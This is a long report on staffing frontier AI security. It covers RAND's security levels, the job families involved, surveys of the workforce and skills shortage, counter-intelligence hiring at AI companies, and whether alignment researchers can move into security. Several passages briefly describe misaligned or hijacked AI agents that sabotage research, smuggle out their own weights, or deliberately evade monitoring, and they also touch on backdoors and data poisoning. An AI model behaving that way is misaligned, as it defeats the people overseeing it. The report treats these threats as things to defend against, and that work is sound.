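# Staffing frontier AI security: the available talent, and how far alignment researchers can switch into it

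## The jobs in frontier AI security and the two groups who might fill them

Frontier AI security means protecting the most capable AI models, and the systems that train and run them, from theft, tampering and unauthorised use. The intruder may be a person or an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build such models and need people to defend them. The obvious recruits are security professionals, who protect information systems for industry or government. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend, are another possible source.

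### What companies have to protect, and from whom

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and whoever copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, focuses on weights for that reason. A thief avoids the cost of training, reportedly $78 million for GPT-4, and pays only to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). A thief also escapes the limits that the company places on its customers, and can immediately use a model that the company has withheld. *AI security*, a 2026 guide from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives the example of Mythos, which Anthropic held back in April 2026 because, by the company's account, the model had found exploitable flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

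Training methods are harder to guard than model weights. In a follow-up to the weights report, RAND observes that this know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, so a company cannot secure it in one place. An engineer can leave with a good idea without copying a file.

The computing clusters, the thousands of linked chips on which models train and run, also need protection. An intruder there can sabotage a training run as well as steal from it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, adds a model's inputs and outputs to the list of assets, since an attacker can poison the inputs and use the outputs to train an imitation.

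The company has to both protect the AI agents working inside it and guard against them. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned or hijacked model as a distinct kind of insider threat, which might spoil research or smuggle out its own weights. They expect defences against foreign states to cover much of this danger, but their draft contains no measures specific to it.

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation and defines a security level (SL) for each class. It also outlines the security team that each level needs.

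| Level | What a system at this level should stop | Security team in RAND's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | It can probably stop amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks. | One person may be enough. |
| SL2 | It can probably stop most professional attackers who are looking for easy targets and spend moderate effort on each. | A qualified team, in-house or external, on call day and night. |
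| SL3 | It can probably stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders such as a disgruntled employee. | At least two dozen people or 5% of all staff, whichever is larger, including one with hands-on experience of state-level hacking. |
| SL4 | It can probably stop most standard operations by leading state hacking groups, which can mount more than 100 of them a year. | About 100 people or more, at least ten of them with state-level experience. |
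| SL5 | It could plausibly stop most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority. | No separate headcount, but a dedicated team hunting for unknown software flaws and probably help from national security agencies. |

Thiergart and colleagues imagine the most capable attacker as about 1,000 experts who are years ahead of public knowledge, with several years to work and up to $1 billion to spend.

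The headcounts are a little misleading for large companies. At a company with 4,000 employees, the five per cent figure for SL3 comes to 200 people, twice the figure for SL4, so moving from SL3 to SL4 mostly takes more experience and authority. People who have worked with or against state hackers usually learned to do so in an intelligence agency, the armed forces or one of a few corporate threat teams. RAND also wants the SL4 team to have what it calls "unreasonable" power to overrule developers, product managers and the company's own leadership, and hiring new people does not in itself give the team that power.

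SL5 is even more demanding. RAND judged in 2024 that no organisation could yet reach it. Thiergart and colleagues belong to a task force that wants companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Their draft requires at least two people with the highest internal clearance in any room with access to the protected network. Keeping one such room open around the clock takes 336 person-hours a week, or more than eight full-time staff before allowing for sick leave. The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help.

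RAND's interviewees disagreed most about these upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If the first group is right, a company mostly needs to hire competent conventional security staff. If the second is right, even a very large team would do little against such an operation, though it would still keep out other attackers.

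The interviewees did agree that insiders are a serious danger. RAND asked how likely a single operation would be to plant a trained candidate on the staff of an average technology company with basic defences. The estimates were at most 20% for a crime syndicate, 40 to 60% for a standard state operation and more than 80% for a top-priority state operation. A company that expands its security team in a hurry may make this kind of infiltration easier.

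### Eight families of work

The jobs fall into eight families. The boundaries are rough, and at a small company one person may cover several.

- Infrastructure and cloud security controls who and what can reach the weights over the network. An ordinary task is building the gateway through which researchers experiment on a model without being able to copy it. In one of RAND's designs they may send in any code they like, but the server releases at most 400 kilobytes an hour. A one-terabyte model would take nearly three centuries to leak out at that rate, or under thirty years if a thief could make do with a tenth of the data, as RAND advises companies to assume.

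- Hardware and data-centre security deals with chips, cables, doors and walls. When a shipment of AI chips arrives, somebody has to test a sample. Does the chip reject software that lacks a valid signature, and does it keep the host computer out of its memory? Thiergart and colleagues ask for this check before a company accepts the delivery.

- Detection and incident response starts from the assumption that someone may already be inside. An analyst might plant a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has permission to use, then investigate whenever anything opens it. RAND includes such decoys at SL3 while noting that many experts think them ineffective.

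- Offensive testing means breaking in on purpose. The company gives the testers an employee's login and the source code, and they try to get the weights out. At SL4 RAND wants the outside testers to have a record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services.

- Insider risk and counter-intelligence concerns people who have legitimate access. Much of it is unglamorous: following up a colleague's report that somebody has started asking for files he does not need, for instance. Such reports are worth having. RAND cites a US Defense Department study in which, in almost 40% of cases that ended in the conviction of an employee for taking information, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

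- Security of the model itself covers tampering and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave when it meets a particular input. Attackers can plant them through training data. One routine job is to go through data that an automated filter has quarantined and decide whether it may enter the training set. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best filters available do not stop a sophisticated attacker.

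- Containment and monitoring of AI agents often goes by the name "AI control". The people who do it limit what an agent can reach and watch what it does, on the assumption that it may be working against them. RAND describes a test that suits this family well: engineers place a program inside the sealed environment that keeps trying to copy itself and contact the internet, and they fix whatever lets it through.

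- Standards and policy turns all of this into requirements that companies can adopt and outsiders can check. Thiergart and colleagues worked through a US government catalogue of security controls and wrote down what an AI company should add. Where the catalogue has a general rule that two people must approve certain commands, for example, they specify that one of the two must be a cleared custodian if the command touches the weights.

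Supply-chain work is split between two job families. Checking where chips came from falls under hardware, and checking where data came from falls under model security.

The first five job families would be familiar to banks and defence contractors, which have had to guard secrets and watch their own staff for decades. Model security and agent containment are much younger, and RAND warns that many defences specific to AI are unproven and will change quickly. Because these two fields have less established practice, newcomers have less to catch up on but also less guidance.

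### Other uses of the term "AI security"

The label "AI security" covers much work that doesn't protect frontier models. Abbey Chaver, who surveyed the field for the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, notes that policy circles have begun to say "AI security" where they used to say "AI safety". Under that usage, almost any research on dangerous AI would count. This report's definition of frontier AI security follows Chaver in using the older meaning of security, "protecting information systems against unauthorized use".

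Chaver divides the problems into securing AI and computing power against hostile people, securing systems against rogue AI, and responding to what hackers can do with AI. Only the first two fall within frontier AI security. Using a model to find bugs in a hospital's software is valuable, but it doesn't make the model's own weights any safer. 80,000 Hours draws a similar distinction, observing that many jobs under this heading amount to ordinary cybersecurity with AI tools.

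The term "red-teaming" causes more confusion because the two fields use it differently. In conventional security, a red team attacks an organisation's systems and premises. At an AI company, it may instead try to get a chatbot to give instructions for a weapon. Here, offensive testing means the conventional kind. Getting a model to give forbidden answers counts only if it provides a route to the weights, internal tools or other systems. Chaver leaves AI red-teaming off her list of priorities because she thinks it already has reasonable funding and staff.

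She also excludes research that depends heavily on machine learning, such as interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and experiments on whether models scheme against their developers. 80,000 Hours uses a broader definition that includes the technical work of verifying that countries and companies comply with agreements on AI. Within that work, securing chips fits into the hardware family and setting requirements fits into the standards family.

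These distinctions affect any count of the people working in AI security. An interpretability researcher who starts red-teaming chatbots would be counted under some definitions, even though that work does nothing to prevent theft.

### Security professionals and alignment researchers

A security professional's week is usually a mix of maintenance and interruptions. They review and withdraw access rights, and make sure software updates get installed. At SL3, RAND recommends that staff install critical updates within two days on their own devices and within seven days on systems that serve customers. Security professionals also attend meetings where an engineer proposes a convenient new connection and somebody has to explain how an attacker would use it. Many take turns on call. Good security work often has no visible result, because it prevents break-ins.

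People typically enter this profession from software engineering, IT administration, the armed forces or an intelligence service. Some start with a computer science degree, while others teach themselves by competing in hacking contests. After a few years, they all have practice in the security mindset, the habit of asking how an adversary would make a system fail.

Alignment researchers mainly run experiments. A researcher might suspect that a model behaves better when it can tell it is being tested, write code to compare its behaviour in the two situations, wait for the runs to finish, read several hundred transcripts, and then find that a bug explains half the effect. Others study a model's internal workings or try out training methods meant to make it more honest. The work usually leads to a paper or a change in how a company trains its models. Researchers typically enter the field through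 a doctorate in machine learning, a job in software engineering, or a mentored research fellowship such as MATS.

The two groups already deal with each other at frontier companies, sometimes with friction. Alignment researchers are among the people stricter security would inconvenience most. RAND notes that popular interpretability software gives its users full access to the weights, which breaks the SL3 rules. Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive coding in the zones that hold protected weights, so researchers could run only tested and signed code there. A researcher who moved into security would know which of these restrictions stop useful work and which merely annoy people. That knowledge would help a team designing the gateway, though it falls far short of the expertise needed to keep out an intelligence service.

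The two groups overlap most in agent containment. Someone who designs monitoring for untrustworthy models is already doing security work, whatever their job title, so moving to the security department may change little about their job except who manages them.

### What ten moves would add

If a nonprofit research group concerned with catastrophic risk from AI moves ten of its alignment researchers into security, how much security does that add?

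Ten more people could add a lot, since Chaver puts the current effort on her priority problems at the equivalent of 40 to 60 full-time people, and ten would increase that by roughly a sixth to a quarter. But the gain would be that large only if the ten were as productive as the people already there and nobody else would have done their work. 80,000 Hours doubts the first condition, because it thinks security people can learn about AI far more easily than AI specialists can learn security. The second fails whenever a switcher takes a post that the company would otherwise have given to another capable applicant.

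Which jobs they take also matters. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights and stresses that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. Ten more people guarding the network do little for a company whose weak point is a bribable employee or an unguarded second copy of the weights. Some of the ten may also need access to the weights, and each person with access is one more target for bribery or extortion. RAND's SL3 benchmark allows only 20 people to make copies of the weights, and some of its experts wanted to limit the number of people with any access to the low tens.

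Chaver thinks it highly unlikely that anyone outside the safety community will work on agent containment, which means securing systems against rogue AI. If she is right, a researcher who takes up that problem displaces hardly anyone, whereas one who joins a large company's cloud security team might take a job that other good candidates could have filled. In either case, the ten researchers' alignment work stops unless their old employer can replace them.

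## Where the shortage lies and whom companies and governments already hire

ISC2, a membership body that certifies security professionals, estimated that there were 5.5 million of them worldwide in 2024. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that technical AI safety, a slightly broader field than alignment research, had the equivalent of about 600 full-time people. Chaver's 40 to 60 full-time equivalents on her priority problems equal about one for every 100,000 security professionals.

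These numbers suggest that the world has many potential recruits. If one security professional in a thousand were suited to protecting frontier models, there would be 5,500 candidates, about nine times the number of people in the whole technical safety field. The true share could be far lower, though, because a global headcount doesn't distinguish someone who audits passwords at an insurer from someone who has spent ten years hunting state hackers.

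### How Chaver arrived at 120 people

Chaver listed the organisations working on each problem and estimated that about 120 people at them had contributed to relevant projects. Comparing this number with her full-time figure implies that the average contributor spends between a third and half of their time on the work. She describes her investigation as relatively shallow and says she probably missed independent and unpublished research.

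Her estimates for the separate lines of work add up to between 88 and 150 people. The midpoint is 119, which is presumably where the 120 comes from.

| Work on the shortlist | Contributors, by Chaver's estimate |
|---|---|
| Keeping weights and algorithms secret, for example by building systems to SL5 | 30–40 |
| Preventing sabotage during development, for example by filtering training data and tracing its origin | 30–50 |
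| Controlling who may use a model, and stopping thieves from running stolen models at scale | 2–10 |
| Verifying what a data centre is computing | 20–30 |
| Getting useful work from AI agents that may be untrustworthy, by limiting their permissions and monitoring them | 5–15 |
| Detecting and shutting down AI agents that run without authorisation | 1–5 |

The last two rows, which make up agent containment, total between 6 and 20 people. Chaver found 70 to 80 people working on tests of AI hacking ability and on decoys for AI agents, 120 to 150 on securing code that AI writes, and 150 to 200 on critical infrastructure. She regards hacking tests and critical infrastructure as relatively well resourced. She expects new money from the US government and an OpenAI fund to go mostly towards coping with AI-assisted hackers, a problem that already gets the most mainstream attention.

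Chaver's count of 120 covers people who, in her judgement, had significantly advanced the field with regard to existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. It is not a count of the staff who defend frontier companies, and an engineer who reviews access rights full-time at OpenAI might not qualify. One large company that met RAND's SL3 benchmark could have more than 120 security staff on its own, so a full count of defenders would probably be several times higher than Chaver's. Ten newcomers would be a big addition to the group inventing new defences, but not to the group operating existing ones.

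Chaver thinks frontier AI security most lacks midcareer security engineers who have worked at a frontier company, at one of the largest cloud providers or in national security. She also wants founders, people who know the infrastructure and hardware that machine learning runs on, and people who can write standards and argue for them. She gives lower priority to specialists in formal verification (proving mathematically that a program does what it should) and to academic security researchers, whose work she finds hard to integrate into products that companies will adopt.

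Her list doesn't include experience in alignment experiments, partly because her survey excluded such research. Still, an employer using the list would look first at a cloud company's security department.

Some of the problems also have too few employers. Chaver imagines a chain in which a policy institute proposes a solution, a technical organisation builds it, and industry or government adopts it. Her example is location verification for AI chips. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, promoted the idea, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentioned it, and Nvidia later developed it as a feature.

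The middle of this chain is often missing. Policy institutes such as RAND are established enough to take on more people, but few organisations outside the frontier companies build anything. Startups such as Irregular can fill some of the gap, but they have to sell what customers want now, which can fall well short of SL5. An engineer who wants to develop containment for AI agents outside a frontier company may have nowhere to apply.

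Chaver's employer, Coefficient Giving, offers grants for career changes and invites proposals for new organisations, so it has some reason to stress how few people work on these problems, though Chaver presents the post as her own opinion. The grants also suggest that at least some of these problems need a competent founder more than money.

### What ordinary employers lack

For years ISC2 published an estimate of the "workforce gap", the number of additional security professionals that organisations needed. The 2024 figure was about 4.8 million, almost as large as the existing workforce. The estimate could include people whom organisations needed but had no money to hire, so it was not a count of vacancies, though people often mistook it for one.

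ISC2 dropped the figure from its next edition. According to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, it did so because respondents felt that "skills shortages eclipse the impact of staff shortages alone". For that edition, ISC2 (2025) surveyed 16,029 practitioners and decision-makers in May and June 2025. Of these, 59% reported critical or significant skill needs on their teams, up from 44% a year earlier, and 5% reported none.

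A lack of money was about as big an obstacle to hiring as a lack of candidates. MeriTalk reports that 30% of respondents could not find people with critical skills, while 29% lacked the funds to hire them. Although the industry was supposedly short of millions of workers, budget cuts had affected 36% of respondents and layoffs 24%, each down one percentage point from 2024.

SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) reports a survey of 947 security leaders and recruiters, more than half of them in North America. When they had to choose between "not having the right staff" and "not enough staff" as the bigger problem, 60% chose the first. A year earlier, the two answers were only four points apart.

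Posts for experts with at least 15 years' experience were the hardest to fill for 27% of organisations, while entry-level posts were the hardest for 4%. More than half of senior hires took six months or longer.

ISC2 makes money from certification and SANS from courses, so it suits both to find that skills are the main problem. The hiring figures are harder to dismiss, because SANS gains little from reporting that beginners are easy to find. These figures matter for alignment researchers with no security record, who would start at entry level, where employers have the least trouble hiring.

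Demand also varies by specialism. In ISC2's survey, 41% of respondents said their teams needed AI skills and 36% said they needed cloud security skills. MeriTalk notes that the need for digital forensics and incident response (reconstructing and containing a break-in) was lower than in previous years.

SANS Institute similarly found that, among organisations where AI had changed people's roles, 32% had reduced the number of security analysts, 26% threat-intelligence analysts and 22% incident responders. Only 16% of organisations reported a fall in headcount, so many of those affected may have moved to other work. SANS worries about these cuts because, it says, future experts used to learn the trade in such jobs. If that is right, today's glut of beginners and shortage of experts could both get worse.

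Organisations are creating jobs that combine security and AI. Of those adding roles, 34% had filled a post for a specialist in AI or machine-learning security. Rob T. Lee, the institute's chief AI officer, found more than 2,500 advertisements for such engineers in March 2026. Most of these jobs probably involve work such as protecting a bank's chatbot or a retailer's customer data, but they will give some security professionals practice with AI systems.

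Many cybersecurity workers are already studying AI in their own time or on the job. Almost half of ISC2's respondents were building general knowledge of AI, and 35% were learning about AI products' vulnerabilities. Much of this learning may be shallow, but in a workforce of 5.5 million, even a small minority who study seriously could outnumber all the alignment researchers available to move.

### The rush for security leaders in 2026

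Hiring picked up in 2026 after two lean years. The Indian Express reported in May that security postings on the job site Glassdoor were 11% higher in the first quarter than a year before. Demand for security executives seems to have risen much faster. Austin Cowan, who recruits them at the search firm Heidrick & Struggles, said requests that used to come once a year now came every week. Michael Piacente of Hitch Partners, another search firm, said demand had risen fivefold to sevenfold since the previous autumn and that his firm had turned clients away.

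Piacente connected the demand for highly technical executives with Anthropic's preview of Mythos. Companies also had more AI-written code to check, some of it full of mistakes. Headhunters have an interest in describing their market as frantic, and requests to two firms are a poor measure of an entire profession. But if Piacente is even roughly right, the contrast with Glassdoor's 11% fits the surveys in suggesting that employers are competing for a small group of senior people.

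The same article describes Brian Gaudenti, a security engineer with more than a decade of experience detecting and investigating threats. He left a large technology company in November 2025 and at first struggled to find work. After seeing other engineers write code with AI tools, he built some web apps and music projects and added them to his portfolio. In April he got a job building an AI startup's security team.

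Gaudenti already had the security experience, which takes ten years to acquire, and within a few months he learned enough about AI to satisfy an employer. One man's job search proves little, but it does show that someone can retrain from security into AI security. An alignment researcher who wants to make the switch already knows AI but still needs the ten years of security experience.

### The counter-intelligence staff at frontier companies

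The best hiring data in frontier AI security cover counter-intelligence, the work of detecting and thwarting spies, and come from Revelio Labs, a company that tracks employment. Ma (2026) reports in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* that Anthropic hired nine people for this work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November. OpenAI hired nine in 2025 and 22 in 2026, according to *AI-jättarna slåss om oväntad kompetens* on the Swedish business site Dagens PS. *Nejžádanější profese ve světě umělé inteligence*, from the Czech outlet CzechCrunch, reports that the chipmaker Nvidia hired 16 in 2026.

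These are probably hires, but that isn't certain. Ma's article and the Swedish and Czech reports describe people the companies took on. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, uses a word for recruitment that could also cover job advertisements. In *Help wanted*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, Revelio, which collects data on both staff and postings, refers only to roles "being posted", and the report gives no counts. The agreement between outlets is weaker evidence than it looks because Sweden's Dagens PS took its Anthropic figures from Fortune, which published Ma's article.

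The number of job advertisements could differ greatly from the number of hires. The research organisation Epoch AI points out that one advertisement may lead to one hire, ten or none. Counts of advertisements also vary. Help Net Security's *OpenAI and Anthropic are pulling in different directions* describes a study that found a little over 400 open roles at Anthropic, while Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* gives 954.

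If the figures do mean hires, Anthropic took on 56 counter-intelligence staff in about three years, nearly half as many as Chaver's total for her entire shortlist. Its yearly counter-intelligence hires rose by 136%, but its whole workforce grew by 146% in a year, according to Revelio Labs, so the hiring roughly kept pace with the number of employees whom spies might recruit.

OpenAI advertised for a senior investigator who could pursue a complicated case for months, piecing together computer logs, access records and interviews. Huxiu reports that the post required at least eight years of experience in investigations or a related field. In early 2024, OpenAI had asked for only three years when it advertised for an insider-risk investigator. The comparison suggests that the company now wants people who can run cases without much supervision, but it doesn't prove that standards have risen across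 the team, because the two jobs differ in seniority.

Anthropic advertised for an engineer to track groups of hackers who target AI companies and cloud servers. In another advertisement, described by Dagens PS, it sought someone to search data centres for listening devices and unauthorised radio transmitters, and to stop equipment from leaking information through its electromagnetic emissions. Intelligence agencies have dealt with such leaks for decades, but few people in ordinary technology companies have had reason to learn about them.

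Several of the well-known people named in press coverage are advisers or directors who do not do daily security work such as checking logs. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency (NSA), joined OpenAI's board in June 2024. David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, a former NSA cybersecurity director, sit on the national security advisory council that Anthropic set up in August 2025. They can help the companies reach officials in Washington and tell executives what a state attacker might do.

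The operational recruits are less well known. One is Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI and became OpenAI's global head of corporate security in August 2025 (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Constantin also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles, which involve watching its own staff. The newspaper relied on a person familiar with each company's plans and did not give the number of recruits from each agency.

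The companies have concrete reasons for this hiring. In October 2026 OpenAI fired an engineer after finding a recording device behind a television in a room used by executives. He has pleaded not guilty to illegally intercepting communications. Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there. Most of the year's hiring probably happened before the device was found, so that incident can't explain the whole increase.

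Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a security firm, told Reuters that "demand outstrips the supply of people with relevant experience". Huxiu reports him as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic still cannot fill their posts, but his words in The Straits Times do not go that far. The shortage he describes is plausible. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, was advertising in Taiwan for an intelligence officer with at least ten years of counter-intelligence experience. Government agencies produce such people slowly, and no course can train them quickly.

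Frontier companies are also hiring people to prevent catastrophic misuse by customers. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) describes such recruitment at Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that biological attacks worry him most. This work would suit some alignment researchers, but most of it falls outside frontier AI security. The study of about 1,080 job advertisements that Help Net Security describes lists Anthropic's security, research and misuse roles together, without a separate figure for security. A company can therefore expand its "safety and security" staff substantially without adding many people who protect model weights.

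### Governments as employers and as a source of recruits

Governments train many of the people frontier companies now want, and employ others to assess the companies' models. But government capacity has not grown steadily. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure. In the first half of 2025 it lost about 1,000 people, roughly a third of its staff, to buyouts, resignations and dismissals, according to press reports at the time.

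Cuts on that scale leave experienced defenders looking for work. Some may be good candidates for detection or infrastructure jobs at a frontier company. Fewer will have the hands-on experience of state-level hacking that RAND wants at SL3 and above, because CISA's work is mainly civilian defence. A frontier company that hires former CISA staff improves its own security, but may leave the government less able to help when a foreign state attacks.

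The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute recruit people to test what frontier models can do, including how well the models find and exploit software flaws. The UK institute also studies how to control untrustworthy AI agents. Much of this work is designing experiments, so the two bodies compete for researchers with alignment groups at least as much as with security departments.

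Training programmes are better at supplying beginners than experts. SANS Institute reports that Singapore's Cyber Security Agency has trained more than 22,000 people since 2020, but this doesn't directly supply the experts with 15 years' experience whom employers struggle to find.

Governments also create demand for security staff when they regulate. The share of organisations telling SANS that regulation affected their hiring rose from 40% in 2025 to 95% in 2026, though part of that jump may come from a change in the question or the sample. The figures for specific rules are more informative: 30% of respondents had felt the effect of NIS2, a European Union cybersecurity law, and 29% that of CMMC, the Pentagon's security requirements for contractors. Every company that must comply needs people who can document and check its defences, and frontier companies recruit from the same pool for standards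 work.

### Which jobs lack people, money or anyone assigned to them

Frontier companies have funded posts for work on insider risk but too few experienced investigators to fill them. They have much the same problem with offensive testing at the highest level. In infrastructure and cloud security the wider workforce is huge, but Chaver's preferred recruits already work for the largest cloud providers or other frontier companies, so hiring one often just moves the vacancy to another employer.

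Hardware security requires an even narrower combination of skills. Chaver found 20 to 30 people working on data-centre verification, who need to understand both AI chips and attackers with physical access to them. Detection and incident response looks better supplied, at least at junior level, because ordinary employers have been cutting such roles. A frontier company could probably fill a monitoring rota fairly easily but still spend months looking for someone to lead it.

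Institutions that work on standards and policy can take more people, but they lack applicants who have a strong technical security background, can draft rules that companies will accept, and are willing to work in committees.

Money is the more serious constraint for ordinary employers, including some of frontier companies' suppliers. A third of ISC2's respondents said their organisations lacked the resources to staff their teams adequately. An understaffed supplier may be the easiest way for an attacker to get into a much better defended company, and retraining alignment researchers would not help the supplier pay to hire them.

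Long-term technical work on protecting weights and keeping training data clean is also hard to fund outside the frontier companies. Customers do not yet pay enough for SL5-level protection to support many startups. Grants can cover some of this work, but only once someone has set up an organisation to receive them.

Agent containment is the family that most clearly has nobody assigned to it. Any business that lets AI agents into its systems has a commercial reason to restrict them, so Chaver may be too pessimistic in predicting that nobody outside the safety community will take up the problem. SANS Institute found that only 21% of organisations had a comprehensive AI security framework, so demand for containment could still grow a lot.

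The products that ordinary businesses buy will probably be designed for agents that make mistakes or that an outsider has hijacked. A frontier company also has to consider an agent that understands the monitoring and deliberately evades it. Fewer paying customers worry about this, and Chaver's estimates suggest that only a handful of people work on it full time.

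## Which skills alignment researchers bring to each security job

Alignment researchers could be useful almost immediately in containing agents and securing the models themselves. In most of the other job families, companies advertise for five or more years of experience that alignment work does not provide.

This comparison assumes a researcher who has spent a few years running experiments on language models and has never held a security job. Such a person writes decent Python, knows how companies train and test models, reads a lot of model output and can write up findings clearly. A few alignment researchers instead came from security engineering, and others do mathematics and rarely use a computing cluster.

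Job adverts are an imperfect guide to what employers will accept. Anthropic encourages people to apply for its *Security Engineer* post in threat intelligence even if they lack some of the qualifications listed in the advert.

In the table below, "with training" covers what a person can learn from courses, practice and supervised work. The last column covers what people normally get only by having done the job. The sorting is a judgement based on the job adverts and the nature of the work, not a measurement of how switchers perform.

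| Job family | Transfers now | Transfers with training | Does not transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and cloud security | Knowledge of how researchers use clusters and weights | Cloud permissions, network design | A record of running large live systems |
| Hardware and data-centre security | Very little | Low-level programming, basics of firmware | Years of finding hardware flaws, searching for bugs, running guarded sites |
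| Detection and incident response | Python, data analysis, reading AI agents' logs | Detection rules, malware analysis, forensics | Deep knowledge of particular hacking groups, trusted contacts |
| Offensive testing | Testing models, directing AI agents | Breaking into networks, web applications and cloud accounts | Experience of state-level hacking |
| Insider risk and counter-intelligence | Clear writing, some log analysis | Monitoring tools | Interviewing suspects, running cases, recognising a spy's approach |
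| Security of the model itself | Experiments on backdoors and poisoned data, tests of defences | Protecting the systems that collect and store data | Very little |
| Containment and monitoring of AI agents | Designing monitors, reading transcripts, judging model behaviour | Sealed environments, permissions, live alerts | Experience of defending a service day and night |
| Standards and policy | Technical writing, knowledge of AI development | Security frameworks, audit methods | A reputation among auditors and regulators |

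### Infrastructure, hardware and data centres

An alignment researcher's knowledge of how colleagues work can help a security team decide who may see which projects. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reports that, according to people familiar with the company, anybody who could access OpenAI's code could also see the technical details of many of its projects. In a case like this, a researcher can explain which projects need to share information, but somebody else has to redesign the permissions, move every user and program over to them, and repair whatever breaks.

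One unnamed person told NDTV that in August 2026 an OpenAI executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure. Production engineers keep live services running, and they already have much of the systems knowledge that an alignment researcher would have to learn. Engineers who maintain the tools for experiments on alignment teams are in a similar position, so they are probably better candidates for infrastructure jobs than colleagues who mainly design the experiments.

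The gap is much wider in hardware. Anthropic's *Offensive Hardware Security Engineer, Platform Security* (2026) advertises a job finding flaws in firmware, the software built into chips and circuit boards. The minimum qualifications include a record of auditing complex, security-critical systems and fluency in C and assembly, languages that give programmers close control over a machine. Candidates also need hands-on experience with secure boot, which stops a machine from starting with unauthorised software, and with attestation, which lets a machine prove what software it is running.

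For this post, Anthropic prefers candidates with at least eight years in systems security and five or more talks at leading conferences. Previous work on the security of AI infrastructure is last on its list of preferences. Alignment researchers write Python that runs many layers of software above the code this engineer would audit, so years of using AI chips teach them very little about how to attack the chips.

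The same list includes a background in formal verification, which a few mathematically minded alignment researchers have. Chaver ranks formal verification specialists low, while 80,000 Hours thinks they can do a lot of good in research. For this job, proof skills would help only someone who already knew firmware.

Demand for hardware skills is likely to grow because Anthropic is starting to run its own data centres. A company that rents computers can leave much of their protection to the cloud provider, but Anthropic's *Data Center Security Engineer* advert describes a team responsible for everything "from the physical facility up to the booted node" (a node is a single server in the cluster).

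Some of the work is physical security at data centers. Anthropic's *Area Lead, Data Center Security Operations* (2026) calls for someone who spends most weeks on site, knows the guards and the local emergency services, and gets things done through contractors they do not manage. The company also wants someone who can solve vague problems without an established method. Researchers do that for a living, but so do many site managers, who also have the other qualifications.

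The job of finding listening devices, which Dagens PS described, is even further from alignment research. Whoever does it must be able to distinguish an illicit transmitter from the legitimate equipment in a data centre, and know where people hide such devices. A researcher trained in physics or electrical engineering might understand the signals but would still have to learn how to search.

### Intruders, break-ins and insiders

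Anthropic's threat-intelligence engineer uses what hacking groups have done elsewhere to improve the company's alerts. Anthropic asks for at least five years of hands-on work at an organisation that faced sophisticated attackers. Candidates should know particular state or criminal groups in depth, and be able to analyse malware and write rules that trigger alerts. They should also write concise prose and production-quality Python.

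Alignment researchers more or less have the last two. Research code often has to work only once, with its author watching, whereas an alerting system has to work unattended at any hour. A good programmer could learn to write detection rules and reverse-engineer malware. Knowledge of a specific hacking group is harder to get, because much of the evidence is held by the companies and agencies the group has attacked. Anthropic wants people who already have contacts in the field and a history of trading information with them, but a newcomer has no information to trade.

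An alignment researcher could instead apply for a junior monitoring job. But the SANS Institute found that employers have been cutting those jobs, so the researcher would be competing with people who have already done the work.

Offensive testers need to know how networks, web applications and cloud accounts fail. Alignment researchers who red-team models know how to make a model misbehave, which is a narrower skill. Huxiu describes a test that showed the difference. Cathedral, a security company founded by four former members of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office, took part in Anthropic's programme for finding vulnerabilities. It targeted the outside software that Anthropic used for personnel, customer records and IT, rather than Anthropic's own systems.

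Within 12 hours, Cathedral's AI agent had reached meeting notes, salaries and internal messages about Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic said the test affected a limited number of systems and no weights or code. The messages would still have interested a rival or a foreign government, and expertise in Claude's inner workings would have done little to protect them.

An AI agent did this work, which gives alignment researchers some chance of moving into it. People who measure models' hacking ability know how to set an agent a long task and how to tell when it has cheated. Anthropic's preferences for the hardware post include experience automating security tests with language models. But security professionals can buy the same agents, and they can better judge whether a flaw an agent reports is real.

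Alignment researchers have least to offer in insider risk. Anthropic's *Insider Risk Investigator* advert specifies five to eight years in insider risk, corporate investigations or a related field, including three to five years of conducting investigative interviews. OpenAI's *Senior Global Security Investigator* advert requires at least eight years' experience and also covers checking suppliers. According to Huxiu, it also includes writing complicated queries in four kinds of monitoring software: those that collect logs, watch individual devices, flag data leaving the company and detect changes in people's behaviour.

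A researcher used to large data sets could learn the investigator's software fairly easily, but experiments on language models don't prepare anyone to interview a colleague. That colleague may be frightened, innocent and about to call a lawyer, and a clumsy question can ruin both the case and the colleague's career.

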